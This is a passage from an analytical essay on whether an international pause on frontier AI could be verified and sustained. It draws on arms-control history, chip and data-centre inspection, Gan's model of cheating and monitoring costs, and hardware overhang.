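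These cases only partly support the concern that democracies would keep to a pause while other countries gained an advantage by breaking it. Germany's secret work by itself gave it only a temporary advantage, and historians can identify no advantage from the Soviet germ weapons. Democracies also don't always stay in agreements. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) notes that both the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms treaties over the past 20 years. The United States also left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by one of the plan's contributors, treats that deal as a warning of how quickly an agreement can collapse.

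Scher and colleagues borrow a little from many treaties. Their training limit resembles a 1974 cap on the size of underground nuclear tests, and their chip inventories resemble the lists of battleships that governments exchanged in 1922. Their challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of most treaties, and they point out that international inspectors already visit its nuclear sites under a special arrangement. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, which may still fail. This caution is necessary because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

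Another campaign is named after the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Its leader, Guerreschi, hopes to persuade President Trump to seek a similar treaty on AI. The Soviet Union rejected the original plan, so it is not a precedent for a rival accepting such an offer.

### Why the record counts against a pause

Four of the six high-value restraints scored earlier broke, and few technologies have promised as much as advanced AI. A government that gives it up would lose both military power and economic growth. Nuclear-armed states never faced quite this choice, because a country can do without nuclear weapons and still get electricity from reactors.

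AI also belongs in the hardest of Vaynman and Volpe's four categories, since outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian use and both sectors depend on the technology. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no change an inspector could see. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons while leaving most of the chemical industry alone, but a treaty on AI can't separate the weapon from the product in this way.

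A limit on computation would weaken over time even if everyone obeyed it, because technical progress lets developers build stronger models every year with the same amount. By contrast, a 35,000-ton limit on battleships meant much the same in 1936 as in 1922. Some models also become more capable without a new training run when they compute for longer before answering.

The advantage gained by cheating might also be permanent. If superintelligence gave its owner control over everyone else, injured countries could no longer carry out the kind of retaliation Ikle wanted them to threaten.

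Existing American limits on chip exports have been poorly enforced. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in which Singapore prosecutors charged three men with lying about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. These examples show how easily chips and computing time cross borders, but they are weaker evidence about how well a treaty would be enforced, because China never accepted the export limits, and under a treaty its own officials would be helping to count the chips.

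### Why the record also gives some hope

Most of the leading developers are in two countries, so an agreement could begin with two governments, as the missile-defence and INF treaties did. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends checking computing power partly because AI's reliance on it is likely to grow. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in.

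Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could therefore find the large sites fairly quickly, but a violator might spread a smaller project across many buildings.

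Supporters of Plan A disagree about how much computing power a cheat could keep. *Introducing Plan A* puts the share of existing chips that inspectors would miss at 1.5%, while *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. According to the first article, a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, inspectors would have far longer to find it than they had to find most of the secret programmes in the historical record. But the estimate comes from the plan's supporters and concerns an inspection system that nobody has built, and an unexpected improvement in algorithms could shorten the decade considerably.

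AI can be compared with older technologies more exactly if its hardware and software are separated.

| | What outsiders can see | Fastest route to something usable | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | a hull in an open yard | years | each ship needs its own steel and guns |
| Nuclear material | reactors and most large plants | months, if used fuel is in store | designs spread easily, plutonium does not |
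| Germ weapons | very little | under a year from a reserve factory | a small sample can grow into a stockpile |
| AI data centres | most large sites | about 4 months for the fastest build so far | chips come from a few factories |
| Trained AI models | nothing | immediate | anyone who has the file can copy it |

AI hardware is fairly easy to detect, like a battleship, while a finished model is harder to detect, like a germ. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a forbidden training run before it ended. Daley (2026) remarks in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

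Another reason for hope is that a country that secretly built a system it couldn't control would be among the victims. But this deters only governments that believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

### How long would a pause stay safe?

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan estimates it would take longer, because a trailing rival learns much of what it knows from the leader. When the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to learn from it and has to rely on its own slower research.

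In the simplest version of his model, the leader's lead in months understates how long it can safely halt:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the rival's progress that comes from the leader divided by the progress that comes from its own research, measured when the halt begins. If u is 3.9, about 80% of the rival's progress comes from the leader and the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, so a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If the rival learns nothing from the leader, the ratio is 1 and it needs only six months.

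During a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A rival that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. In both cases the rival still appears to be six months behind, so the leader may not notice that it has less time to react.

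Gan then asks whether both countries would accept enough monitoring to deter cheating. He gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if they race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detecting it in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%. With less time to detect cheating, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring, which uses up more points. A country will give up at most 1.5 points for monitoring, which is what it gains by avoiding a race. Under Gan's assumption about how many points monitoring uses up, 1.5 is enough only while the rival needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

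| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | never |

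Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and anyone who started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before it ended, so halving the cost of monitoring protects nearly the whole pause. But Plan A's pause would last 60 months, and on the original assumptions cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through.

Most of these inputs are guesses, as Gan acknowledges. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up are the AI Futures Project's judgments, though *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a similar estimate of about seven months for the American lead. The points and the price of monitoring are illustrative. The model has no false alarms, and it counts losing the lead during the pause as a serious loss, although in Gan's main example the original leader still finishes first. The dates are therefore not forecasts, but they move for a plausible reason.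 If countries keep adding chips during a pause, monitoring has to improve to stay as useful as it was at the start.

Two further results are less favorable to a pause. A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds about 68% of the time. By his formula, reducing that success rate to 5% from the start would cost about four and a half times what either country gains from cooperating.

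A danger great enough to make both countries want a pause can also make them unwilling to punish cheating. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe about 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival overtake it than start racing again. The rival therefore has no reason to fear the leader's threat to resume racing. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable, but even then cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

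### Would AI leap ahead when the pause ended?

Some safety researchers oppose a pause because chips would keep improving while it lasted. When it ended, companies could use several years of hardware improvements at once, and AI might advance faster than anyone could adapt. They call this stored-up potential a hardware overhang.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found no good example. He was looking for a steady trend that an outside event had interrupted and that then quickly returned to its old line. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and one with 21 case studies.

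The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Few people had much reason to build such cars, so the delay might have been shorter for a more important technology. For alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, no comparable costs were found, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

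Heninger suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The recombinant DNA pause fits this pattern, since strict guidelines replaced it. He also suggests that investors and talented people move elsewhere while a ban lasts, and he expects chip-makers to invest less if their main customers have to stop.

His search is useful evidence against assuming a leap is inevitable, but it can't rule one out. Very few of the technologies he looked at had clearly been interrupted from outside, so most of the graphs did not test the idea. None of the inputs he describes improved as fast as Gan assumes computing power will. His explanation about chip-makers also fails for Plan A, because that plan would deliberately build more data centres during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal then broke down, the race would be much faster and more dangerous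 than if nobody had slowed down.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years, compared with about a 20% chance of a secret project overtaking it. History gives some support to this ranking, since the naval treaties, the missile-defence treaty and New START all ended openly. A pause therefore needs rules for leaving as well as inspectors. Finke found that none of the major treaties he surveyed defines when its purpose has been achieved. He recommends that a new organisation set conditions for resuming development, and that a country leaving early give four months' notice, which is how long the fastest builders have needed to build a large data centre.

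Plan A prepares for a breakdown of the deal by making the extra chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would wreck its machines before the other could seize them, and both would return to a smaller reserve. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable machines may tempt someone to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side had weapons that could survive an attack, whereas Plan A would make data centres deliberately vulnerable. One possible reply is that the chips are supposed to be destroyed if the deal fails, but their owners would have to agree to this when they most wanted to keep them.

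### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Dodge and Hochberg think it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon, because it is a general industrial capability that inspectors can't count. Their proposal that the United States deny China advanced chips, including ones already in circulation, weakens this objection, because somebody would also have to know where those chips are. They could answer that controlling sales is easier than inspecting how a rival uses what it has. That is true, but it is an argument about which controls work best, and by making it they would concede that some part of AI can be controlled.

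Scher and colleagues, who favour a treaty, identify a more serious difference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, but an agreement against superintelligence would fail if anyone built one. Several restraints that "mostly held" would count as failures by this standard. A supporter can reply that a violation would not immediately produce a superintelligence, so early detection would leave time to stop it. That reply is reasonable while building a superintelligence takes thousands of chips and many months, but it would fail if a small hidden cluster were enough.

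Daley accepts the comparison as a guide to inspection but not to strategy. The superpowers could limit missiles partly because neither expected to escape the other's retaliation. A country that expects AI to give it a permanent lead has less reason to accept limits, or even to reveal what it is doing. He also warns that AI will make inspections more revealing, since software can infer a laboratory's plans from records of its chip use, power consumption and hiring. Governments may then release less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead their rivals to demand more access.

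Plan A faces the same trade-off between transparency and security. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that if companies published nearly all their training methods, about 38% of progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form. Under the strictest secrecy, the figure would fall to 7%, but the public would learn almost nothing about whether the systems were safe.

Daley suggests designing monitors that reveal only whether a country is complying, and letting the inspected side check what they record, much as the INF negotiators did with their sensor at a missile factory. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a determined government. He also describes a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them,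 without limiting their size. This would not stop a race, but a country would have less to gain by cheating, and inspectors would gain experience that a later pause would need.
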